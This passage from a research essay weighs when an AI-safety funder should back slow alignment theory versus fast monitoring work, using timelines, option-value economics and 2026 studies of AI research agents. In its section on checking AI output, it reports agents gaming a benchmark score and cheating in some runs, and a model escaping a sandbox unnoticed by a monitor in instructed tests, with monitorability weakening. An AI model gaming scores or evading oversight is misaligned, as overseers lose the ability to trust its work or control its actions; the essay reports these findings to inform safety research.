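| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
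| Value of the future, as reported | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both authors rate 2035 highest. They worry that AI in 2027 would advance so fast that a small group could seize power, and that by 2045 China would be much more likely to lead. Mia puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate everyone else) at 10% in the earliest scenario and 50% in the latest.

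For Mia, the future is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. Someone working to reduce takeover risk should therefore concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if their work would reduce the risk by at least 29% more there, or 54% more on Will's figures. For example, if their work would cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, the same effort would have to cut it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario on Mia's figures, or 1.5 on Will's.

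The thresholds are fairly close even though Mia's figures are several times higher than Will's. Most of that gap comes from their estimates of whether people with good-enough values would have power, and much of it cancels out when each author compares one date with another. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With that correction, somebody using Mia's figures would need to reduce the risk by 75% more in 2045 than in 2035 to prefer the later date. The note gives 93% for Mia and 58% for Will. The 2027 thresholds don't change.

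Nearly all of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the last two probabilities, which are also the ones Mia and Will trust least. If only the first two counted, the future would be worth just 4% more in 2035 on Mia's figures and 6% more on Will's. Mia describes making "illegible guesses" at both of the last two, and Will is particularly unsure about reflection and bargaining.

Before making the estimates, they thought that later would probably be better, and they had not fully appreciated how much a Chinese lead might matter. They now say they could easily put 2027 first if they used a slightly different model or repeated the exercise on another day. They care more about the general point that the value of averting a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

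Even if the thresholds are right, neglect could easily outweigh them. Applying them to the earlier starting case would only reduce early work's advantage from threefold to about 2.3 or 1.9 times. The relative probability of the scenarios also matters more than the thresholds. A funder who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one would have to double the thresholds, so work aimed at 2027 would need to reduce the risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as work aimed at 2035.

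### Different dates for workers, funders and reformers

Forethought recommends different dates for different people. It thinks experienced people who can start immediately can probably pass the threshold for 2027, while funders should concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035, when they might be able to pay for AI labour. If an AI system can do a research task, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without recruiting anyone. Slower progress would probably also lengthen the period in which AI systems of roughly human ability are both useful and under control.

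Those working to improve the long-run future should tentatively focus on scenarios in which AI arrives around 2045, mainly because people are more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late. Suppose the chance of avoiding one is 60% in an early scenario and 80% in a late one. A reform that would improve the future equally in both is then worth a third more in the late scenario. But Forethought doesn't know whether reformers could achieve as much in both. By 2045 they might understand the problems better but have less influence, because many people in AI safety now work at or with today's leading companies, whereas governments or Chinese firms may be in charge by then.

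Today's methods might also be unusually safe. Current models learn a lot about human values from human text, and Forethought thinks it would be much harder to teach those values to an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games. AI that arrives early will probably resemble today's models, which is a reason to expect less risk from it. Forethought still thinks the risk is probably lower if AI arrives late.

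For our funder, the advice gives some support to funding the mathematicians, who would finish two years before the end of 2035. It doesn't show that funders who care about 2035 should pay for slow research now, since they could save the money instead. But a seven-year programme that starts in 2033 can't finish by 2035, however much they have saved. If the theory needs seven years of successive steps, the work has to begin by the end of 2028.

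Ord and Forethought are not independent sources on this question. Forethought's *Toby Ord* page lists him as a research affiliate, and Cotton-Barratt commented on drafts of the January note.

### Where the odds are near even

People who are pessimistic about alignment if advanced AI arrives early can have another reason to prepare for it arriving late. A little more work probably won't change the outcome in a scenario where alignment is almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed. Extra work is most likely to be decisive where the odds are close to even. On a graph of the chance of success against effort, this gives an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

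The shape of the returns curve depends on beliefs about how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule assumes that people have little idea of the difficulty. If they instead have a best guess, and think the problem is less likely to be much easier or much harder, extra work helps most when total effort is already near the amount that guess implies.

The most common version is the logistic curve. If x measures effort on a suitable scale, the chance of success is

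P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and a small increase in x raises P in proportion to P × (1 − P). That product is largest when P is 50%. For example, suppose a project improves the odds of success by a tenth, whatever they were before.

| Chance of success before the project | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 0.4 |

A pessimist who thinks alignment has a 5% chance of succeeding if AI comes early and a 50% chance if it comes late would do about five times as much good in the late scenario. An optimist who puts those chances at 50% and 95% would do over five times as much good in the early one. So two people with the same timelines can reasonably choose opposite projects because they disagree about the danger. The pessimist should still work on the early scenario if its probability is above about 83%.

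Delaney's *What timelines to act on* describes a related strategy called "playing to your outs". Somebody who expects disaster might notice that AI arrives late in most of the futures where people survive, and prepare for those futures. This reasoning can exaggerate the case for work on late AI. Suppose a pessimist gives early AI an 80% probability, and puts the chance of survival at 5% if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late. Survival with late AI is then 2.5 times as likely as survival with early AI (0.2 × 0.5 against 0.8 × 0.05). But work on late AI is only about 1.3 times as valuable, because the early scenario is so much more likely.

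One reply is that this reasoning can excuse neglecting what will probably happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it is unlikely but possible that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027, and that a plan which assumes more time than that is not a good plan. Someone who thinks the situation is hopeless if advanced AI arrives early has a motive to plan for a more comfortable future. If everyone in the field did this, nobody would notice if the problem of early AI was easier than it looked.

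The curve gives some support to this reply, because the pessimist's 5% might be wrong. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that the true figure is 40%, the expected benefit of work on early AI almost doubles. Neglect could matter even more. If the early field is a sixth of the size and a unit of work therefore improves the odds about six times as much, the pessimist's reason to prefer late AI disappears. The 5% may also be only the chance that alignment research succeeds in time, and the same person might think a pause much more achievable.

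So the S-shaped curve is a reason, particularly for pessimists, to put some effort into scenarios where AI arrives late. A funder who uses the curve to abandon a likely scenario altogether should be able to explain why the odds of success in that scenario are so low and why nobody could raise them much.

### After the autumn of 2026

In the interview, which Wiblin recorded on 2 July, Ord's median for transformative AI was still 2038, although Ord couldn't rule it out within nine months. Ord also gave a new reason why changes to the economy might be delayed. A system might become extremely intelligent inside a data centre but still lack the experience needed for senior jobs, and gaining that experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. However, an AI might not need decades of business experience to become dangerous.

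That was before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led many forecasters to move their dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, now expect that in 2027 AI will become able to replace a company's human researchers if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Kokotajlo was Ord's main example of somebody with a broad distribution, so this change bears directly on the argument for slow work.

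METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

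Forethought has also moved towards earlier dates. In its post *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls the assessment strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks AI is adding more research labour than expected, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the acceleration. The post doesn't revise the January estimates of leverage, but it affects two of their premises, because Forethought expects faster acceleration to increase both the risk of takeover and the risk that a few people seize power.

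Some of the old disagreement about timelines remains. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then decided that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. METR measured the automation of AI research. People with late timelines often accept that this could happen soon, but think a shortage of data from other fields will then hold AI back. METR's assessment provides no evidence about whether it will, so it shouldn't persuade them to drop their late dates.

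Ord's argument therefore still applies, but slow work now needs a larger advantage. Suppose our funder gives half its weight to Ord's forecast and half to a forecast with a 50% chance of top-expert AI before 2028, the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues. Suppose also that the theory is worthless under the second forecast. The mathematicians' programme then keeps about 35% of its value and the engineers' project at most 70%, so the theory's potential benefit would have to be about twice as large. If the funder gives the early forecast nine-tenths of the weight, the theory's potential benefit would have to be nearly eight times as large. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI that can take over AI research is a little less likely than not to arrive in 2027, also rejects any plan with no fallback if it takes longer.

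## The case for starting long research that AI systems could finish

Under the basic rule for discounting slow work, a theory half finished at the deadline is worthless. Nesov disagrees, because people could ask capable AI systems to continue it. If nobody had started the theory, people would have to rely more completely on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov therefore thinks it reasonable to prioritise research that people alone could not make practical for decades, even if capable AI is coming soon.

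On this view, the mathematicians' project could still succeed if the deadline comes before December 2033, as long as somebody has AI systems that are good at research, and enough time to use them, before the deadline. The mathematicians' own part might last only a year or two.

This could matter a lot to a funder who expects AI early. With nine-tenths of the weight on the early forecast and one-tenth on Ord's, the theory had to promise nearly eight times as much good as the monitoring project, assuming it was worthless under the early forecast. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, guesses that short timelines make long research about ten times less useful. If the theory keeps a tenth of its value under the early forecast, it has to promise only about 3.4 times as much good. With equal weight on the two forecasts, the requirement falls only from 2.0 to 1.8 times.

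### Time saved and direction given

Suppose AI systems become good enough to do the research in December 2028, two years into the mathematicians' seven-year project, and then complete every remaining stage several times faster than people could.

| How many times faster AI works | Time to finish if people have done two years | Time to finish from nothing | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 months | 42 months | 12 months |
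| 5 | 12 months | 17 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 8.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 20 | 3 months | 4.2 months | 1.2 months |

The faster the AI works, the less time a human head start saves. Saving a couple of months could still be decisive if the deadline comes soon after AI researchers arrive, but the case for starting has to rest mostly on pointing them in a better direction. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody hands the theory over in time, and that the human start raises the AI's chance of reaching a usable theory from 10% to 30%. The start is worth 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of the value of a finished theory, which matches Charbel-Raphaël's guess. If the AI would have had a 28% chance anyway, the start is worth only 1%. The value of starting therefore depends heavily on how badly AI researchers would choose their direction without help.

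The table gives speeds through successive stages, and running more copies of an AI may not increase those speeds much. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research need not double progress, because a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Some steps also depend on earlier ones, so even a thousand copies can't build on a theorem until one of them has found it.

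### Work that somebody else can continue

A research group that expects to hand its programme over to AI systems has to write down what the problem is, what would count as a solution, which partial results it trusts and how to check an answer, much of which it could keep in people's heads if it expected to finish the work itself. Nesov thinks AIs will advance a line of research better if people already understand it well, so turning a confused question into a clear one counts as progress even if nobody answers it.

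One commenter on the post concluded that, if AI help is close, what matters most is having a framework for verifying an approach and information about whether the approach will ultimately work. This favours starting with the hardest part, because an AI researcher would learn little from two years of easy lemmas about whether the central step is possible.

Failed attempts are worth recording too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues note in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that scientists usually publish only what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed despite much effort. An AI that starts from published papers may repeat those failures.

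### Trials with human directions

Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also tested how much direction AI agents need to do research. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a small version of the problem people will have in supervising AI smarter than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

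The agents improved much faster when each began with a different, rather vague research direction. When they chose their own directions, they soon settled on the same few approaches. But a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance led to much worse results. Many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents wasted computing power on them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, devised methods for seven of these failures. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents,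 because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

This is some evidence against Nesov. If an experienced researcher's idea doesn't help an agent, a half-finished theory might not help much either. But in both trials, people had already defined success by giving the agents a numerical score to improve. Agent foundations has no such score, and neither trial tested whether human work helps there. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports on a less well-defined task, creating new benchmarks, and finds that people still play a pivotal role in directing AI researchers, particularly in forming ideas. That supports Nesov a little, though designing a benchmark is still very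 different from working out what it means for a system to have goals.

### Leaving the engineering until later

In a comment on Nesov's post, Jurkovic drew another conclusion from the prospect of AI help: people should delay engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap compared with other work. An earlier essay, *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, gives the general condition. Let T be the date when a faster research technology arrives, D the time the project would take with it, and U the date when anyone will first use the results. Starting now is inefficient if

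T + D ≤ U.

The essay imagines a Project Uranus, a five-year study of how to exploit the planet's natural resources once people can reach it. If a tool that speeds up the study will be ready long before the first voyage, the researchers can wait for the tool.

In AI safety, nobody knows when a tool will be needed or how quickly future AI agents could build it. Suppose a toolkit for studying the inside of a model would take two years to build today, but only four months with the agents available in early 2028. If the toolkit is needed at the end of 2029, its builders should wait for those agents. If it is needed in summer 2027, they couldn't finish in time even by starting today, and should build something simpler. A basic monitor for AI agents can't wait, because companies already use agents that should be monitored.

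Some slow work has to start early because AI cannot shorten it. A commenter cites research on ageing, which needs measurements of the same people over decades. Records of how successive AI models behave in ordinary use might also need to start early, since nobody can collect them later.

Together, the two arguments change the order in which work should be done. Suppose a team has two years of conceptual work and three years of programming to do. After two years, AI will make the programming six times as fast and the conceptual work only 1.5 times as fast. The team will finish in 2.5 years if it starts with the conceptual work, but in 3.5 years if it starts with the programming. A funder who decided how much to spend on each kind of work, but not which to do first, could therefore lose a year. The example also contradicts the usual advice to do practical work first and theory later, although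 that advice still holds for tools that people need straight away.

The example assumes that AI will speed up programming more than thinking. This fits Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, in which all the researchers interviewed thought that engineering tasks would drive the automation of AI research over the following five years. They also described forming hypotheses and planning as vital, though these took relatively little of their time.

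The latest figures partly support them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how often agents completed tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share they completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so the agents may have improved less than the figures suggest.

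Some engineering is still hard for AI, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. A funder should therefore ask what kind of engineering a project needs before postponing it.

OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that planning was only a minimal part of what the agents wrote for researchers up to August. This might mean that agents plan badly or that people seldom ask them to plan. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement, but they also said that an agent had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. When asked about ideas behind the previous model, they had credited those ideas to people. If AI's judgement keeps improving, it will be less useful for humans to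 start research that AI systems could finish.

### Who would run the research

A theory left for AI systems to finish is useful only if someone assigns them to it. Jurkovic thinks the leaders of AI companies will probably decide what their AI systems research, and are unlikely to assign any to a programme they don't respect. He recommends that researchers focus on building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, and that they become the kind of experts companies hire to supervise large numbers of agents.

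John Wentworth replied that company leaders are unlikely to matter much. He argued that no company keeps a large lead for long, and that outsiders can use nearly the best models as long as one leading company sells access, so researchers should learn to use AI researchers themselves. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies have most of the computing power. Once AI can automate research, they may use more of that power on their own projects than they sell to the public, and outsiders would fall behind. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, suggested that companies might also stop selling models that are too useful to hackers. If progress had become very fast by then, a model 90 days behind the best might be far less capable.

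OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some support to both objections. After early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined the model to more secure research environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, that class of model used 59% less computing power the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction applied inside the company, so it doesn't show that outsiders will lose access. The shift to other models suggests that spare computing power is quickly put to other uses, and that a theory programme would have to compete for it.

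For now, outsiders can afford to use AI agents heavily. The agents in the first Anthropic trial cost about $22 an hour each. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A foundation could pay for several mathematicians to use agents at that rate, and theory usually needs fewer large training runs than other AI research. The funder should include the agents in the mathematicians' budget, and perhaps save some money for when better ones arrive.

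### Wrong starts and lost time

Charbel-Raphaël's main objection is that if AI is only months or a few years away, time for deep theory would be better spent on monitoring current models or on government policy. He also suspects motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on a theory will welcome an argument that it still matters.

The cost may be smaller than it looks, because the funder need not commit to all seven years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the mathematicians planned to hand their work over to it then, the first stage would last 15 months and cost less than a fifth of the full programme. If the AI researcher was late, the funder could decide whether to continue. Using specialists for long research also takes less away from near-term work than using money does, because a specialist in decision theory may not be much use to a monitoring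 team.

A bad theory could do harm as well as waste time. Charbel-Raphaël doubts that current agent foundations research is heading in the right direction, and worries that AI researchers would entrench its mistakes. He suggests giving them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. It would help to fund two or three rival approaches and let researchers abandon them. Chen and colleagues told their agents to implement each human idea faithfully, try to improve it, and drop it if something else clearly worked better. That instruction would be harder to follow with a theory, because there may be no agreed way to tell which approach is working better.

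### Checking what comes back

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. It gives the same result whether a careful mathematician or a dishonest AI wrote the proof. No such program exists for checking whether the results of an experiment on today's models apply to next year's, so readers depend much more on the author's judgement and honesty.

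In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call tasks "crisp" if they have clear standards of success and "fuzzy" if they don't. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because training an AI on human approval will then teach it to make the mistakes that people don't notice. They argue that people could release a dangerous system by accident as a result, even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

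Combining evidence is one such task. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. But if they all rest on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and would mislead them all, that chance is at least 1 in 20. AI systems that do research and were trained the same way are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here people might discover the error only after releasing the model.

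Research with a numerical score still requires judgement. When Wen and colleagues let their agents submit answers as often as they liked, some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find the right ones. The researchers had not predicted this or any of the agents' other tricks. One of the better methods also gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a production-scale Claude model. Chen and colleagues used stricter safeguards and still detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

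In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) proposes starting with the research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. A huge amount of that work could then help people automate the conceptual research safely. This order seems sensible, but a reply to the essay points out that research on making AI more capable has an advantage at every stage. Companies can ultimately judge that research by objective measures such as revenue, but they can evaluate alignment only by human judgement, which may be faulty. If so, AI could speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work. Haiku, a commenter on Nesov's post, goes further and expects the AIs doing the research to be misaligned.

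The people receiving the work could monitor how the AI produces it as well as check the result. In May 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked, but depended on properties that future systems might lack, such as reasoning in readable text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that by December many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

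A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In another test, AISI told models to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall.

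The models in these tests were acting under instruction, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a core approach to safety. But the trend is a concern for anyone planning to hand research that needs judgement to an AI. It also gives the funder a reason to stop treating the two projects purely as rivals, because the mathematicians may need the engineers' monitors before they can trust an AI with the conceptual part of their theory.

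### Human theory when proofs are cheap

In the first half of 2026, David Demitri Africa tentatively estimated that AI would automate well-defined theoretical work 6 to 12 months after experimental machine learning work. That now looks too pessimistic about theory. AI systems have since proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, while OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. The comparison is loose, because a famous proof may have taken enormous computing power and is weak evidence of how often AI fails on other problems. But it is no longer safe to assume that AI will automate engineering before mathematics.

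AI proofs still create work for people. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October, many with versions written for a proof checker. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, after a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Computer checking can catch such errors, so mathematicians who want to hand over a theory to AI systems have good reason to state it in a form that a proof checker can read.

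No proof checker can check whether the mathematicians have defined the right thing. Suppose they want to prove that a system's goals stay fixed while its abilities grow, and they define its goals as a description stored in its memory. An AI might correctly prove that the description never changes. But the theorem would be almost useless, because the system could still start interpreting the description differently and behave in ways nobody wanted.

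Jurkovic's reasoning about engineering therefore also applies to proofs, and people shouldn't spend years on one that AI may soon find in days. Early human theory is more valuable when it supplies good definitions than when it supplies long proofs of statements that are already clear, which are largely redundant. The definitions could become redundant too if AI learns to choose them well, but somebody would still have to recognise a good one. People who have spent a year or two finding out why the obvious definitions fail will probably be better at that.

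The mathematicians could start using this help now instead of waiting until 2028. They could write a definition, state what ought to follow from it, and ask today's models for a proof or a counterexample. If they got a counterexample within a week, they would know that either the definition or their expectation was wrong, which might otherwise have taken them months to discover. Work that needs seven years of human effort might then take much less time, so the funder should ask for a new estimate before rejecting it as too slow.

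## The case for staying flexible and committing later

Either project would commit the funder in December 2026 to a guess about what people will need years later. The funder could instead keep most of its money and choose after learning more. Ord argued for something close to this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014).

Ord argued for delaying specific research because it is hard to foresee which work will be useful, but he named three kinds of work that are worth more if done early. Course setting means finding out whether the field is going in the wrong direction and, if so, correcting it. Self-improvement means lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree or better management. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by investing money or recruiting people. Money, influence and committed supporters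 can go to whichever problem turns out to matter, so they lose less of their value if a forecast is wrong. Ord thought it quite plausible that early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value.

Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from building a movement or setting its direction, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. But he still wanted some research done early, because it would show whether a risk was credible and which parts of it mattered. It could also win academic respect and keep supporters interested, since a movement that stays abstract for too long is hard to maintain. In a later postscript, he accepted Cotton-Barratt's argument that early research hedges against a risk that arrives sooner than expected.

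### When there may not be 25 years

In 2014, Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the leading AI researchers surveyed, it was 2050. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Now 2040 is only 14 years away, and many informed people expect such AI much sooner.

Movement building loses the most value when the schedule shortens. Ord thought that an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. But a movement that grows by 20% a year takes 25 years to become a hundred times as large, and in three years it grows only 1.7-fold. If the deadline also has a constant hazard rate of 15% a year, each year of growth raises the labour a funder can expect before the deadline by only about 3%. Recruiting somebody who can start useful work next month is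 still worthwhile, but its value no longer depends on decades of compounding. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too quickly might change its values or collapse, so funders can't safely make up for lost time by recruiting as fast as possible.

The value of self-improvement depends on how long it takes. A three-month course in machine learning may help before 2029, but a doctorate started now probably won't. The case for course setting remains strongest, because it can be quick. The funder could spend a month asking AI companies whether they would install the engineers' monitor, and the answer might change how it spends the next two years.

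Nearsightedness, Ord's reason for waiting, is also less of a problem over three years than over 30, so a near deadline weakens that reason as well as leaving less time to wait. Money is flexible only if somebody can turn it into work quickly, which may be hard before the earliest deadlines.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a more exact account of when to delay. It began in 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article, analysed irreversible decisions about the environment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model, in which a planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, but a planner who waits can decide again in the next period, after learning what each choice is worth.

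For example, suppose that preserving the land in the second period will be worth 10, and developing it will be worth either 18 or 0, with equal probability. A planner who has to settle the second-period choice today compares 10 with an average of 9, preserves the land and gets 10. A planner who can wait for the news will develop if the figure is 18 and preserve if it is 0, for an average of 14. The difference of 4 is the option value. If A and B are the second-period values of the two choices, it is

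E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

The option value is never negative, because the planner can always ignore the news. But it is zero if no possible news would change the decision. If development could be worth at most 8, the planner would preserve the land anyway and gain nothing from learning the exact figure. A funder that says it is "keeping its options open" should therefore be able to name something it might learn that would change its choice. The planner must also weigh the option value against whatever it loses in the first period by delaying.

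Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to businesses, and Fisher showed that its option value is formally the same. A firm that can build a factory has what economists call a real option. It resembles a call option, which is the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost of building.

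*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now gives an expected profit of $300 in today's money, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises gives $386, so the firm should wait.

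The firm in this example is sure it can still build next year. If the opportunity might disappear first, the firm would have to multiply the $386 by the probability that the opportunity remains. Building now would be better if the chance of losing the opportunity were above about 22%.

Like the factory, a research grant can't be fully undone. A funder can't recover two years of salaries once it has paid them, and Pindyck notes that hiring can be partly irreversible because firms pay to recruit, train and dismiss people. But researchers can sometimes take their skills to another problem, so a grant is less of a commitment than a steel plant.

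### How far benefits should exceed costs

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) works out how good a project should look before an investor commits to it. Let V be the present value of the project's benefits if it began today, I its unrecoverable cost, and r the interest rate. V changes unpredictably, and σ is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. Let δ be the yearly return, as a share of V, that the investor gives up by not owning the project, so V grows on average by r − δ a year. Let λ be the yearly chance that the opportunity to start disappears.

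Suppose the investor, who doesn't mind risk, plans to start as soon as V reaches a threshold V\*. A promise of one dollar at that moment, if the opportunity still exists, is worth (V/V\*)^β today, where β is the root above 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − (r + λ) = 0.

The opportunity is therefore worth (V\* − I) × (V/V\*)^β. A higher threshold brings a larger profit, but the investor will probably wait longer for it and may never get it. The best compromise is to start when

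V/I = β/(β − 1).

When r and δ are both 4%, V has zero expected growth. If σ is 20% and λ is zero, the equation becomes β(β − 1) = 2, so β is 2 and the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A chance of losing the opportunity lowers this threshold.

| Yearly chance of losing the opportunity, λ | β if σ = 20% | Threshold V/I if σ = 20% | Threshold V/I if σ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
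| 0% | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| 8% | 3.0 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

McDonald and Siegel had included λ in a 1982 version of the paper, with the example of an inventor whose product might become useless because somebody else releases a better one. The calculation adds λ to the rate at which the investor discounts future profits. If σ is 20% and the project would only break even today, the right to start it later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost when λ is zero and about 11 cents when λ is 20%.

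Nobody can measure σ for a programme in alignment theory, and V has no market price, so a funder can't use the table to work out exactly when to start. The table does show that uncertainty alone can justify turning down a project whose estimated value is somewhat above its cost, and that this reason weakens as the chance of losing the opportunity rises.

### When the deadline also ends unfinished work

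The model assumes that a project keeps its value once started, so the risk λ applies only to an investor who is still waiting. This may be reasonable for a factory. But if the deadline arrives in 2030, the mathematicians will lose their programme unless they have finished it, even if they have already started.

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 15% a year and the risk is spread evenly through each year. The chance of finishing a project of L years is e^(−0.15L). If it starts a year later, the chance is e^(−0.15(L + 1)), which is smaller by a factor of e^(−0.15), or 0.86. The length of the project cancels out, so the engineers and the mathematicians lose the same proportion of their value. Waiting pays only if the year's learning makes the chosen project at least 16% better, because 1/0.86 is 1.16. (If 15% is instead the total chance over a whole year, the factor is 0.85 and the required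 improvement is 18%.)

For example, suppose one of two approaches to a theory is sound, the other is worthless, and the funder can pay for only one. If the funder chose today, it would be guessing. The last column shows how likely the funder must be to choose correctly next year for waiting to be worthwhile.

| Hazard rate per year | Improvement needed to justify a year's wait | Chance of choosing correctly needed next year, up from 50% |
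|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 53% |
| 15% | 16% | 58% |
| 30% | 35% | 67% |
| 50% | 65% | 82% |

At a 15% hazard rate, a one-year delay has to make the programme about 16% more useful to be worthwhile, and a funder can learn enough in a year to achieve more than that. After AI's progress in mathematics during 2026, a funder who had waited might now ask the mathematicians for definitions instead of long proofs, which could easily make the programme 20% more useful. But in some years the funder will learn less, and it has to decide whether to wait before it knows how much it will learn. A two-month delay needs an improvement of only about 2.5%, so it is usually worth taking the time to make a few phone calls.

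These figures assume the money is set aside for alignment, so the funder gains nothing from keeping it past the deadline. They also leave out interest. How fast a foundation should spend its whole endowment is a larger question than when to start one project, because it depends on interest and on what others spend.

A funder who could use the money elsewhere can still apply McDonald and Siegel's threshold, as long as V includes the chance of finishing in time. At a 15% hazard rate and a σ of 20%, the threshold is 1.38. The engineers have a 74% chance of finishing in time, so their finished tools would have to be worth about 1.9 times what they cost. The mathematicians have a 35% chance, so their finished theory would have to be worth about 3.9 times its cost. A near deadline therefore weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't make slow work more attractive. If a programme looks poor today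 because it will probably finish too late, the funder should usually drop or redesign it, since waiting a year would make it finish even later.

### What people learn only by starting

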